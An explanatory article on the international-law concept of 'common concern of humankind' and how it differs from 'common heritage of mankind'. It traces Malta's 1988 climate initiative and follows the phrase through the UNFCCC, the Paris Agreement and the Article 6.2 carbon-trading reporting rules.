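# Common Concern of Humankind: A Weaker Legal Category Than Common Heritage

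## What common concern means and how it differs from common heritage

"Common concern of humankind" is a phrase in international law for a problem that all states share responsibility for, such as climate change or the loss of biological diversity. Early documents use "mankind" instead of "humankind". "Common heritage of mankind" is an older and stronger category. It means that no state can claim a particular place or resource, which belongs instead to humanity as a whole and is ideally managed by an organisation. Common concern doesn't change who owns or governs anything, and establishes only that the problem concerns everyone.

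The standard example of common heritage is the deep seabed beyond the continental shelves of coastal states, which lawyers call the Area. The UN General Assembly (1970) declared the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind in resolution 2749, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made this treaty law in 1982. The convention's section on the Area, the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, forbids states to claim sovereignty over any part of it and forbids anyone, including companies, to appropriate it. Rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf.

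In 1988 the General Assembly recognised climate change as a common concern of mankind, after Malta had asked it to treat the climate as common heritage, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change took up the phrase in 1992. This recognition gave no one title to the atmosphere and created no authority to license emissions on mankind's behalf. States still owned their coal, and the phrase itself did not stop them from burning it.

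### The elements of common heritage

States have never fully agreed on a definition of common heritage. *Forget Me Not* (Lothian 2021), an article on the negotiations for a high seas biodiversity treaty, lists the usual four elements: nobody may appropriate the heritage, it is managed internationally, it is used only for peaceful purposes, and everyone shares the benefits. Jennifer Frakes (2003) counted preservation for later generations as a fifth.

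The seabed rules show how many legal duties can accompany the word "heritage". If a state claims part of the Area, other states must not recognise the claim. The Authority must provide for the equitable sharing of money and other economic benefits from mining, and mining must take particular account of the needs of developing states. The Authority must also promote the transfer of seabed technology to them. All states, including landlocked ones, may use the Area, but only for peaceful purposes. Preservation for later generations has the least support in the text. The Authority must adopt rules against pollution and against damage to marine plants and animals, but none of these articles mentions future generations.

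Common concern drops the first four elements of common heritage. States keep their forests, coalfields and crop varieties. No body manages anything on humankind's behalf, and the governments that attend the climate convention's regular conferences represent only themselves. The phrase has nothing to do with peaceful use. According to Lothian, states share the burden of protecting the environment rather than the proceeds of exploiting it, which is close to the opposite of benefit sharing. Common concern keeps only the fifth element, which concerns future generations, and strengthens it. The 1988 climate resolution names present and future generations in its title.

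| | Common heritage (deep seabed) | Common concern (climate change) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A place and what lies in it: the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals | A problem: change in the Earth's climate and its adverse effects |
| Ownership | Rights belong to mankind as a whole; nobody may appropriate them | No change |
| Effect on sovereignty | No state may claim or exercise it | States keep it, but can no longer treat the problem as purely their own affair |
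| Administering body | The International Seabed Authority, acting for mankind | None that acts for mankind |
| Sharing of benefits | The Authority must provide for it | The phrase does not require it; states share burdens |
| Who may complain of a breach | The Authority may claim for damage on mankind's behalf | Unsettled |

This comparison makes common heritage look somewhat stronger than it is, because the seabed is where the idea has worked best. Elsewhere its record is poor. Lothian notes that the equivalent regime for the Moon never took full effect, and that states almost immediately retreated from describing plant genetic resources as common heritage. Common concern is formally the weaker category, but it has been easier to get into treaties.

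### Why a problem in one case and a place in the other

Treaties generally apply the phrase "common concern" to a problem or task rather than a resource. In the climate convention, the common concern is "change in the Earth's climate and its adverse effects", not the climate itself. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity applies the phrase to the conservation of biological diversity rather than to plants and animals. *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change* (Cottier, Aerni and colleagues, 2014) takes "concern" to mean a commonly recognised, unresolved problem that states should address. One exception is a 2001 treaty on crop plants, which describes plant genetic resources themselves as a common concern, and says "of all countries" where the others say "of humankind".

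Shinya Murase, a Japanese lawyer, gave two reasons for the pattern in his first report on guidelines for the atmosphere, which the United Nations published in 2014. He prepared the guidelines for the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law. First, the law of the sea divides the ocean into zones with their own rules, but air moves across borders, so a legal status that depends on drawing lines around an area fits it badly. Second, common heritage implies that somebody exploits and conserves a resource for mankind's benefit, so somebody must decide who may exploit how much and who receives the gains. For the atmosphere, that would require collective management on a scale that most observers thought premature.

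The institutional reason for not treating the atmosphere as common heritage is conceptually weaker than it looks. Murase's own report describes the atmosphere as a resource with a limited capacity to absorb pollution, and polluters as in effect exploiting it by using up that capacity. The capacity can therefore be allocated, and emissions trading schemes already allocate it. The obstacle was largely that states did not want an authority to do so.

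A large advantage of applying the phrase to a problem is that the problem can lie inside national territory. Common heritage worked for the deep seabed partly because, as Cottier and colleagues point out, no state had ever claimed it. Applying the same status to a rainforest or a coalfield would amount to expropriation. Greenhouse gases come from chimneys and fields inside states, and most of the species that the biodiversity convention protects live inside states too. A declaration of common concern can cover these without affecting anyone's title. Murase takes the legal content of the phrase to be that a government can no longer answer criticism of its air pollution by saying that the matter falls within its domestic jurisdiction, the affairs that each state decides alone.

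Common Home of Humanity, an organisation that wants a stable climate recognised as common heritage, objects that the law treats climate change as a concern but gives the climate itself no legal status. This accurately describes the treaties. Whether heritage status would protect the climate better depends on whether states would accept the administration that comes with it, and in 1988 they would not. Other descriptions of the climate, such as a global commons or a global public good, also raise difficulties.

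### Which problems qualify

In practice, a problem becomes a common concern when states declare it one in a treaty or a General Assembly resolution. Scholars have tried to identify what these problems share. Friedrich Soltau, whose criteria Lothian adopts, lists three features: the interests at stake go beyond those of individual states and involve values of global significance; the threats are grave and potentially irreversible; and protection requires collective action and entails collective responsibility.

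Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025), in *Sovereignty Strikes Back*, object that appeals to global values stir emotion but do not establish which problems count as common concerns. They prefer a threshold that the Swiss trade lawyer Thomas Cottier proposed, under which a shared problem qualifies if it is likely to harm global peace, stability and welfare. This may not be much stricter, because "welfare" seems broad enough to cover almost any serious international problem. The research project that Cottier led applied common concern to economic inequality, monetary instability, migration and marine plastic, among other things.

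### The legal terms

Most disputes about the phrase turn on where it appears and what kind of duty it could support, so a few basic terms matter.

A treaty sets out the binding duties of the states that join it in its numbered articles. The preamble, which comes before article 1, explains why the parties made the agreement and guides how people read the articles, but normally creates no duties. "Common heritage" appears in article 136 of the Law of the Sea Convention, followed by detailed rules. *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources* (Sánchez Castillo, 2020) counts five treaties that use "common concern", and in each the phrase is in the preamble.

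A General Assembly resolution is a text that the UN's member states adopt by vote or by consensus. On most subjects it is a nonbinding recommendation. It can still matter a great deal, as the 1970 seabed resolution did, by providing wording for a later treaty or evidence of what states believe the law to be.

Customary law consists of unwritten rules that bind states generally, including those that never joined a treaty on the subject. A customary rule requires a general practice that states follow because they think the law requires it. One well-established example is a state's duty to ensure that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment beyond its borders. Neither common heritage nor common concern has reached that level of acceptance. *International Treaty Negotiations and the Status of the Principle of the Common Heritage of Mankind* (2023) calls the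 customary status of common heritage controversial because industrialised and developing states disagree over whether resources in common spaces should go to all of mankind or to whoever captures them. Thao and Uy (2023) found that states had not accepted common concern as customary law. Jutta Brunnée, in *Common Areas, Common Heritage, and Common Concern*, argues that both ideas have influenced treaty regimes more than custom.

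An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an international body with the right to ask it. It does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but governments and later courts give it considerable weight. In a 2011 advisory opinion on the seabed, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took the view that the Authority may claim compensation on mankind's behalf for damage to the Area. That opinion is the source for the common heritage entry in the last row of the table. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change in 2025.

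Standing is the right to bring a claim before a court, and ordinarily only the injured state has it. In its 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, however, the International Court of Justice distinguished obligations that a state owes to the international community as a whole, which by their importance are "the concern of all States". Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all". Within a single treaty, the equivalent obligations are called *erga omnes partes*. Each party owes them to all the other parties, so any of those parties has a legal interest in their performance.

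The Court's "concern" differs from the climate convention's. The Court was describing duties that already existed, whereas a declaration of common concern does not itself specify what anyone has to do. Murase cited *Barcelona Traction* when he predicted that common concern would lead to similar duties to protect the atmosphere. But he thought it too early to read the phrase as giving every state standing, since no suitable procedure existed for bringing such claims.

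Three further terms describe what states may have to do about a shared problem. The duty to cooperate requires states to work with each other in good faith. Ahmad and Bogdanova explain that it exists only where states have accepted it or customary international law imposes it, and that lawyers understand it as a duty to follow a process rather than to achieve a particular result. A government that consults, negotiates honestly and then rejects the deal has probably complied.

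Due diligence is the standard of care a state must meet in preventing harm, and it too concerns conduct more than outcome. Under the seabed rules, for example, a state that sponsors a mining company is not liable for damage the company causes by breaking the rules if the state took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to make it comply. The care required depends on the risk and on the state's means. Cottier and colleagues quote the International Law Commission's 1997 view that a state's economic level counts in judging its diligence but cannot excuse it from the duty altogether.

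Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every state must act, but some must do more than others. The 1992 Rio Declaration bases developed countries' greater responsibility on the pressure their societies put on the global environment and on the technology and money they have. Accordingly, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set targets for cutting greenhouse gases for industrialised states but not for developing ones. Cottier and colleagues accept the principle but argue that past emissions cannot be the only measure of responsibility, because that would leave out the emissions of newer industrial economies.

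### Three views of what the phrase is

The most modest view is that "common concern" is a political label, which states use to say publicly that a problem is serious and shared, with no legal consequences. Cottier, in *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law* (2021), reads the climate convention in roughly this way. Its recital of common concern seems to him little more than an observation of the obvious, since climate change affects every human being, although he grants that it also acknowledges a human cause and therefore a responsibility. He says that the mention of common concern in the 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage has no normative dimension, meaning that it prescribes nothing. Cottier is describing the words as states have left them, and he has himself done more than anyone to turn the phrase into something stronger.

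On a middle view, the phrase has legal effect only through other rules, by guiding how judges and governments interpret duties and rights that come from elsewhere. This fits its place in preambles, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties counts as part of the context for interpreting a treaty. Werner Scholtz, one of the scholars Sánchez Castillo surveys, holds a version of this view. He says common concern "greens" the right of states to exploit their own natural resources, so states keep the right but must exercise it with the environment in mind. Murase came close to the same position in his second report, in 2015. According to a United Nations record of the Commission's debate, one member who had originally wanted common heritage accepted the weaker phrase because Murase had shown that it created no specific obligations and merely supplemented two general ones, to protect the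 atmosphere and to cooperate in doing so.

Ahmad and Bogdanova take the most ambitious view, that common concern is a legal principle with duties of its own. They follow Cottier's doctrine, under which a recognised common concern obliges states to cooperate, to act at home and, if cooperation fails, to respond on their own. They concede that no international legal instrument has yet formally endorsed even the duty to cooperate as a consequence of the phrase. This concession deserves some weight because both support the doctrine and wrote their doctorates in Cottier's project.

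Writers can call common concern a "principle" without claiming that a state would break the law by ignoring it. Soltau, in *Common Concern of Humankind*, thinks it can reasonably be described as a principle of international environmental law, but he deliberately leaves customary law out of the discussion. Lothian also calls it a principle while noting that opinion remains divided on whether it binds states as custom. The word's ambiguity troubled a member of the International Law Commission in 2015, who said the Commission should establish the implications of a principle of common concern before recognising it, according to another United Nations record of the debate.

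## Malta's climate proposal of 1988

Malta asked for common heritage in September 1988, but it had adopted the phrase "common concern" by late October, before it submitted its first draft resolution. Neither of its two drafts declared the climate to be common heritage, and the General Assembly recognised a common concern that December. This sequence does not fit the account given by Common Home of Humanity, which is roughly that other states rejected the stronger idea and gave Malta the weaker one as a consolation.

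### The letter of 9 September

The idea came from David Attard, a professor of international law at the University of Malta. Borg (2009), in *Commemorating the 1988 Maltese Initiative on Global Climate Change*, recalls that Attard wrote in *The Times* of London in August 1988, calling for a global strategy to protect the climate. Zahra (2005) mentions a Maltese letter to the same newspaper, probably the same piece, that launched the idea of "The Weather as a World Heritage". Attard then advised the prime minister, Edward Fenech Adami, to take the matter to the United Nations, and the government agreed on 22 August.

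Malta's ambassador to the UN wrote to the Secretary-General on 9 September. The UN's library catalogue lists the letter as Malta's *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (1988) and describes the item as a "declaration proclaiming climate as part of the common heritage of mankind". On 23 September the Assembly added the item to its agenda under a milder title, "Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind". A declaration would have required the Assembly to take a position on the climate's legal status, but delegates could discuss conservation without doing so. It is unclear who softened the title. Attard's own history of the episode in the Maltese law journal Id-Dritt (1989) mentions only the milder one.

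Most of what we know about Attard's role comes from Attard, his student Borg, and the Maltese government, whose foreign ministry later called him "the brainpower behind this initiative". None of these sources is neutral, but their accounts agree, and the foreign minister of the time told the Assembly that Attard was his personal adviser and chaired Malta's committee on climate change.

### The foreign minister's speech

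Vincent Tabone, the foreign minister, introduced the item on 24 October. Manuel Delia (2021), a Maltese blogger, published a transcript. Tabone began with Malta's 1967 proposal on the seabed, which had led to the Law of the Sea Convention. He recalled that some delegates had then suspected Malta of speaking for another state, and he assured the Assembly that nobody had prompted Malta to make the climate proposal either.

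He began by arguing that climate is one of the few natural conditions that determine life on earth, and is therefore part of humanity's natural heritage. Because climate is so essential, he said, individual states could not be left to choose whether to conserve it. Conserving it required a strategy "which transcends State sovereignty in the interests of present and future human generations".

Tabone then qualified the idea heavily. Common heritage, as states had applied it to the Moon and the seabed, involved "major proprietary and economic considerations", because its purpose was to let mankind share the gains from exploiting resources. Protecting the climate was a matter of survival and offered no such gains. Malta therefore wanted to extend the doctrine to the climate "with such modifications as are appropriate". Tabone called climate change "a common concern of mankind, which is a corollary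 of the common-heritage doctrine". Each state could use the climate within its territory as a natural resource for its own development, but could not abuse it to the detriment of mankind.

The word "corollary" overstates how closely Tabone's version followed the common heritage doctrine, because it left out the doctrine's core rule that nobody may appropriate the heritage. If each state may use the climate in its own territory as a resource, the climate's status is very different from that of the seabed. But the word was diplomatically useful because it let Malta present a new and looser idea as a continuation of its most famous success.

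Tabone also did not ask for a climate equivalent of the International Seabed Authority. He asked for a "high-level co-ordinating mechanism" to review the science and its social and economic implications, and suggested that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a new scientific body about to hold its first meeting, could do this.

About a dozen other countries spoke in the debate. Climate Home News (2018) found that all of them backed Malta's call for action and none disputed the science, though some disagreed mildly about the legal framing and which institution should handle the problem. Borg told Alden in an interview that the larger states were sceptical at first and that much of Malta's support came from smaller ones.

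### The two drafts and the resolution

Two days after the speech, Malta submitted its first draft resolution, *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988). Despite the title, its first operative paragraph recognised climate change as "a common concern of mankind", because climate sustains life on earth. That paragraph stayed the same in every later version.

The rest of the text changed a good deal. After informal consultations, Malta submitted a revised draft, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), on 18 November. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and environmental matters, approved it on 23 November, and the full Assembly adopted it on 6 December as Resolution 43/53, under the same title. The wording barely changed after 18 November, so the table treats the revised draft and the resolution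 together. The most visible late edit replaced "utilizing" the IPCC with "through" the IPCC in the request for a review.

| Clause | First draft, 26 October | Revised draft, 18 November, and resolution, 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind | Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind |
| Legal description | Climate change is "a common concern of mankind" | The same |
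| Expected consequences | "severe" | "potentially severe" |
| Cause of warming | "carbon dioxide and other 'greenhouse' gases" | "'greenhouse' gases", with carbon dioxide no longer named |
| Effect on development | "a major challenge to sustainable development" | "an impact on development" |
| Need for action | "urgent action must be taken" | "necessary and timely action should be taken" |
| Other treaties | An appeal to join treaties that protect the environment and the atmosphere | An appeal to consider joining the two ozone treaties, placed in the opening recitals |
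| Existing law | A review of treaties dealing with climate | A review that includes their "possible strengthening" |
| Timetable for the review | Possibly within eighteen months | "as soon as possible" |
| New convention | Elements "for possible inclusion in a future international convention" | Elements "for inclusion in a possible future international convention" |
| Next year's agenda | An item with "common heritage" in its name | "this question" |

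"Heritage" appeared in three places in the first draft: the title, the opening recital and the last paragraph, which dealt with the following year's agenda. The resolution keeps the word only in the opening recital, where the Assembly thanks Malta for proposing an item and quotes the item's name. In the title, "present and future generations" replaced it. "Common concern" therefore replaced the declaration Malta had requested in September, but not an operative clause about heritage, since Malta had never drafted one.

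Most of the other edits made the text more cautious about the science or less demanding of governments. The first draft called for efforts to prevent "further" harm to the climate, which implied that people had already harmed it, and the revised draft dropped "further". The exception was the clause on existing law, which became slightly stronger.

Attard explained one of the edits in a note to his article in Id-Dritt. The word "possible" was moved to describe the convention instead of its elements because several delegations, including those of the United Kingdom and the United States, would not accept wording that implied the Assembly had already approved a convention. The clause mattered to Malta, and on 27 October Attard had told the Second Committee on its behalf that the work should lead to a framework convention, a treaty that sets general rules and leaves detailed commitments to later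 agreements.

The Russian translation suggests that "common concern" had little meaning as a legal term at this stage. The Russian edition of the committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *Сохранение климата как части общего наследия человечества* (1988), contains both the first draft and the text that the committee approved. The English sentence on common concern is identical in both, but in the Russian, climate change "affects the interests of all mankind" in the first draft and is "a common problem of all mankind" in the approved text. Two translators may have worked on the report, but neither seems to have recognised "common concern" as a fixed legal term that needed a consistent translation.

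### What the resolution asked for

Resolution 43/53 urged governments, international organisations and scientific bodies to treat climate change as a priority, to do more research, and to contribute people and money "as appropriate". It also called on governments to work together to prevent harm to the climate, and on industry to play its part. It set no limit on emissions and created no new institution.

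The General Assembly made its most practical request to the heads of the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the two bodies that had set up the IPCC. It asked them to begin a review, through the IPCC, of the science, the social and economic effects, possible responses, existing law and what a convention might contain. The request gave the panel a mandate from the Assembly just as it was starting work, and made a treaty one of its subjects. Its third working group took up the legal questions.

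The phrase "common concern" gave the Assembly a reason to take up the subject, but none of the text's later paragraphs depends on it. Nineteen states joined Malta as sponsors, including the United Kingdom, India, Canada, Australia and several Pacific island states. Both the committee and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. The United States was not a sponsor, and its delegate made a statement after the committee had approved the text.

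### Why Malta gave up heritage

The drafts show that Malta retreated from common heritage, but not why. Attard recorded that the British and Americans objected to the convention rather than to common heritage. Explanations therefore rely partly on what Maltese officials said at the time and partly on inferences of varying strength.

The best-supported reason for choosing "common concern" over "common heritage" is that common heritage implied common ownership, which suited neither the climate nor the activities that change it. Tabone himself raised the proprietary side of the doctrine and set it aside. Borg said two decades later that Attard proposed "common concern" because the phrase reflected the cause of the problem, which was fossil fuel emissions inside national territory. This fits Tabone's assurance that states could go on using the climate within their borders. That would have reassured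 a government that feared losing control over its coal or forests, although neither Tabone nor Borg names a government that raised the fear.

The evidence that states feared an administering body is more circumstantial, and the best of it dates from a few months later. In March 1989, leaders and ministers from twenty-four states met in The Hague to discuss protecting the atmosphere. According to Attard, some of them strongly favoured a new international authority and others refused to create "yet another institution". The declaration they agreed on left open whether to create a new institution or strengthen existing ones. Attard also relayed a report that the United Kingdom had stayed away partly because it opposed a new institution. Governments that resisted an authority for the atmosphere in March are unlikely to have welcomed one the previous autumn.

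The seabed was also a discouraging precedent. The Law of the Sea conference lasted from 1973 to 1982, the United States refused to sign the resulting convention because of its rules on seabed mining, and the convention was still not in force in 1988. Attard reported that some participants at a meeting of legal experts in Ottawa in February 1989 opposed a treaty on the whole atmosphere because they feared another negotiation as long as that one. They were worried about the size of the task rather than the heritage doctrine, so their opposition supports the explanation only indirectly.

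A further explanation is that nobody can own a climate. Borg described it as an intangible resource that extends within and beyond national territories, and thought international law was poorly equipped to deal with it. Common Home of Humanity attributes the failure of Malta's proposal to the law's inability to describe how the planet functions as a system. This is a later inference and probably overstates the role of legal theory. Tabone saw no difficulty in calling the climate a natural resource, and the problems of institutions and sovereignty would have remained even with a perfect legal definition.

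Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, thought common heritage was probably more acceptable than common concern, whereas all of these explanations assume that common concern was easier for states to accept. In a speech on 17 December 1988, which Attard quotes, he recalled that the news from New York had left him "scared". He understood common concern to allow every human being to interfere in everybody else's affairs, and he "could not imagine that anybody could accept that".

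Tolba was right that the two concepts differ, because states had applied common heritage only to places outside their territory, whereas common concern covers factories and power stations within it. Fenech Adami saw this as the phrase's main attraction. In February 1989 he predicted a new legal principle that would let the international community concern itself with harmful activities "even when such activities occur within a State's frontiers". The Shift News' *Self-regulation is destined to fail, we need an international regime* (2021) reports that he and Attard had insisted on the phrase, which is consistent with the paragraph staying unchanged in the drafts.

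Malta exchanged a claim about ownership for one about jurisdiction. States probably accepted the new claim because the resolution attached no duty to it. A government could agree that its emissions concerned everyone and still decide for itself what to do about them.

### What Malta tried to build on the phrase

Attard recognised this problem within a year. In his article he asked whether a state could still refuse to carry out internationally agreed limits on carbon dioxide by arguing that the matter fell within its domestic jurisdiction. He noted that the scope of domestic jurisdiction changes over time. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, had held in 1923 that whether a matter belongs to a state alone depends on the development of international relations. Human rights had since become a legitimate outside concern. He saw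 signs that climate change might follow, but thought it premature to say that it had.

He saw two obstacles. Scientists had not yet reached an authoritative consensus, and he saw little hope of political agreement without one. Developing countries also wanted compensation for measures that would slow their growth. A stronger phrase in the resolution would not have removed either obstacle.

Malta meanwhile tried to give common concern more legal force. In 1989 it sent the IPCC's third working group a list of elements for a climate convention. It wanted the convention's main text, and not just its preamble, to recognise climate change as a common concern. It also proposed a duty not to cause climate change, a ministerial body with regulatory and decision-making functions, and a compulsory procedure for settling disputes that could end in a binding decision by the International Court of Justice.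 Malta no longer used the term common heritage, but its list kept some elements of that doctrine, such as the rule that states could use the climate only for peaceful purposes.

The phrase spread quickly. The Hague declaration cited the resolution's recognition of climate change as a common concern, and in October 1989 the Commonwealth's leaders applied the same words to environmental threats in general. Malta told the General Assembly that year that the resolution had characterised climate change as "the" common concern of mankind, which is slightly stronger than the resolution's actual wording, "a" common concern.

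Malta also proposed a resolution in 1989 that would have called environmental damage in areas beyond national jurisdiction a common concern. Common heritage had its best chance in these areas, because no state had coal or forests there to protect. Malta's choice of "common concern" even there suggests that it had come to prefer the phrase and was no longer using it merely to calm fears about sovereignty.

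### The experts' meeting of December 1990

By 1990 many governments had used the phrase without agreeing on what it implied. UNEP brought a group of legal experts to the University of Malta from 13 to 15 December to examine the concept. Officials and scholars attended, along with Manfred Lachs, a Polish judge of the International Court of Justice. *The Meeting of the Group of Legal Experts* (Attard, 1991) collects the background documents, including a note from Tolba, extracts from the Court's decisions and declarations from recent summits.

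The experts associated the phrase with a fair sharing of the burdens of protecting the environment, as Lothian and others do today. They also thought it involved all countries, and future generations as well as the present one. This describes how countries should cooperate, but it is not a rule a court could apply. The experts did not work out how to divide the burdens, or what would happen to a state that refused its share.

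By then, governments had repeated the phrase in resolutions and declarations for two years, but no treaty in force contained it. On 21 December, six days after the meeting ended, the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention by June 1992.

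## The climate convention and the Paris Agreement

Negotiators finished the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and governments began signing it in Rio de Janeiro the following month. The phrase "common concern" appears in the preamble, although Malta had wanted it in the main text.

### The recital and its neighbours

In the first of the 23 recitals in the preamble to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parties acknowledge that "change in the Earth's climate and its adverse effects are a common concern ..." (UNFCCC secretariat, *Full Text of the Convention*).

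The negotiators slightly changed the wording of Resolution 43/53. They replaced "mankind" with "humankind", dropped the explanation that climate sustains life on earth, and added the "adverse effects", which article 1 defines as environmental changes that do significant harm to ecosystems, economies or human health and welfare. The common concern therefore includes both emissions and the harm they contribute to, such as the flooding of an island that emits almost nothing.

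The climate itself is still not the object of concern. The negotiators had a term for it, "climate system", which covers the planet's air, water, living things and rock and their interactions. They used the term in the convention's objective and in the last recital, which states the parties' determination to protect the system for present and future generations. The treaty thus protects the climate system without settling who, if anyone, owns it.

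Several nearby recitals protect governments from what "common concern" might otherwise imply. The eighth recalls that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to prevent damage beyond their borders. The ninth reaffirms sovereignty in international cooperation on climate change. The tenth recognizes that environmental standards that suit some countries may impose unwarranted costs on others, especially developing ones. These recitals seem to answer Mostafa Tolba's fear that common concern would let everyone interfere in everyone else's affairs.

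In the preamble, the parties also note that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that developing countries' share will grow as they meet their needs. In the sixth recital, they call for "the widest possible cooperation by all countries", in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities. They base this call on "the global nature of climate change" and don't mention common concern. This makes it harder to read a duty to cooperate into the phrase "common concern", although global nature and common concern are close enough that a lawyer could treat them as one idea.

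### The articles that do the work

The phrase "common concern of humankind" appears in the convention's preamble but not in its articles (United Nations, 1992). Article 2 sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate system. Article 3 lists principles, mostly worded with "should". They include a rule on trade restrictions and the principle that developed countries should take the lead.

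Article 4 contains most of the binding commitments, which are worded with "shall". Every party must compile an inventory of its emissions, run a national programme to limit climate change and adapt to it, and cooperate on technology and research. Developed countries must also adopt policies that limit their emissions. The article mentions a return to 1990 levels only as an aim, so a government that adopted policies and missed the target could argue that it had complied. The Kyoto Protocol later set firm numerical limits.

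Differentiated responsibilities are clearest in the rules on money. The richer developed countries must provide "new and additional" funds to cover the full agreed cost of developing countries' reports. They must also pay the agreed incremental cost of developing countries' climate measures, which is roughly the extra cost of choosing the cleaner option. Under article 4, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver the money and technology. These rules set out who owes what much more specifically than "common concern" does.

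Article 12 requires each party to send the conference of the parties its emissions inventory and a general description of what it is doing to implement the convention. Developed countries must add detailed estimates of what their policies will achieve. A developed country had to send its first report within six months after the convention entered into force for it. Most developing countries had three years, and the least developed countries could report at their discretion.

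The rules on disputes are much weaker than the compulsory procedure Malta had proposed. Under article 14, a state goes before the International Court of Justice only if it has accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. Otherwise, after twelve months of failed talks, either side can demand conciliation, which produces a recommendation that the parties must consider in good faith.

### Why the conference of the parties is not a trustee

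The convention did create an institution, the conference of the parties, which is a regular meeting of all the states that have joined. Article 7 makes it the convention's "supreme body". It reviews how the parties are carrying out the treaty, adopts reports, sets up subsidiary bodies and makes recommendations. It also guides the financial mechanism, which existing international organisations operate. According to Cottier and colleagues, its decisions have created new institutions such as the Green Climate Fund, which channels money to developing countries.

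Common heritage requires a trustee or manager that holds something on behalf of others and decides who may use it. The International Seabed Authority does this for the minerals of the deep seabed, and a company needs a contract from it to mine there. The conference of the parties has no title to the atmosphere, and nobody needs its permission to build a coal plant. It can help coordinate national measures, but only if two or more parties ask it to.

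Governments run both the Seabed Authority and the climate convention, but the two differ in how far members can bind one another. A three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment to the climate convention as a last resort, but the amendment binds only states that accept it. The parties also failed for decades to agree on a general voting rule, so they took most decisions by consensus. This makes them a weak trustee, because they need the consent of the states whose use they are supposed to restrain.

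This arrangement suits a common concern reasonably well. If each state keeps its own coal and forests, the shared institution has little to manage directly, but it can compare, question and finance what states do.

### The Paris recital on human rights

The eleventh recital of the 2015 Paris Agreement's preamble also calls climate change a "common concern of humankind". This was a complete statement in the 1992 convention, but in the Paris Agreement it opens a longer sentence saying that parties should "respect, promote and consider" their human rights obligations when they act on climate change. The sentence also lists health, development, gender equality, the empowerment of women, fairness between generations, and the rights of groups such as indigenous peoples, migrants and children.

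The drafters limited the recital's reach. They chose "should" over "shall", and they referred to the parties' "respective obligations", meaning duties each state already has. They also tied the recital to action that states take to address climate change, so it covers a government that evicts villagers to plant a carbon-absorbing forest more clearly than one that takes no action as rising seas flood a village.

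Because the recital focuses on climate measures, it later became useful for carbon trading, in which one country pays for a project in another and people living near the project may have little say in it.

### How the recital became a reporting duty

Under the Paris Agreement each state sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution. Article 6, paragraph 2 lets one state count an emission cut made in another towards its own target, through an arrangement known in the rules as a "cooperative approach". The state that sells the cut then adds the same amount back to its own emissions account, so that the cut isn't counted twice.

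The parties adopted the detailed rules in Glasgow in November 2021, as decision 2/CMA.3. UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (2021) contains the president's final proposal. Under paragraph 18, a participating state must submit an initial report with "comprehensive information" on a long list of points. The report must describe how each cooperative approach will, among other things, "Reflect the eleventh preambular paragraph of the Paris Agreement" (item (i)(ii)). The rule then repeats the text of that paragraph, including the words "common concern of humankind".

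The report is due by the time the state authorises the credits or, if the state considers it practical, with its next two-yearly climate report. Paragraph 19 extends the duty to each further trading arrangement. Paragraph 22(g) requires the state to explain every two years how each arrangement reflects the recital. Gender Climate Tracker's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* reproduces the adopted wording, which matches the proposal on this point.

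Parties "shall" thus report on a recital that is itself worded as "should." The new duty requires only a description and sets no standard that the project must meet. It applies only to states that choose to trade, so a large emitter that stays out of the market never has to explain how its policies reflect the common concern. Its legal force is also debatable, since the rules are a decision of the parties and not part of the treaty. Article 6 requires traders to follow the parties' guidance on accounting, but accounting does not include human rights.

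### What Switzerland reported

Switzerland was one of the first buyers. Its *Initial report referred to in decision 2/CMA.3, annex, chapter IV.A* (2023) describes three arrangements, including one that pays Ghanaian rice farmers to let their fields dry out between floodings, which reduces methane emissions. The government expected the scheme to save about 1.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by the end of 2030.

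Switzerland said that its agreement with Ghana puts the recital into practice "in a robust manner" because it denies recognition to credits if there is evidence of human rights violations in carrying out the project. It added that the rice project carried no risk on any of the listed points, and that the UN Development Programme would screen the project with a tool that grades the probability and impact of possible harms from 1 to 5.

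The rule about losing credits is a real sanction, but it comes from a contract between two states and has only a weak connection to common concern. The Swiss answer for the rice scheme covers human rights and vulnerable groups but doesn't explain what follows from calling climate change a common concern, and the rules don't seem to require such an explanation. A Swiss presentation at a UN workshop in April 2023 (Fellermeyer, 2023) gave the item on the recital as an example of how little guidance states had on how much detail to provide.

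### What the reviewers could do about it

Teams of experts review the reports. In the first round, held in Bonn in October 2024, eleven experts examined reports from six states: Ghana, Guyana, Suriname, Switzerland, Thailand and Vanuatu. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review under Article 6, paragraph 2* (2025), on Ghana, shows the method. For each weak point, the reviewers summarised what Ghana had reported, stated what was wrong, summarised anything Ghana had added during the review, and recommended what to include next time. They found, for instance, that the information on whether the rice scheme could increase global emissions was not "sufficiently transparent or complete".

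The UNFCCC secretariat's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025) compiles the results of the five reviews the experts had completed. Reporting on the recital was among the items where the experts found inconsistencies with the rules and where states most often struggled to provide enough information. Three of the states needed help to report on it. This is at least evidence that the reviewers took the item seriously and did not accept just any answer.

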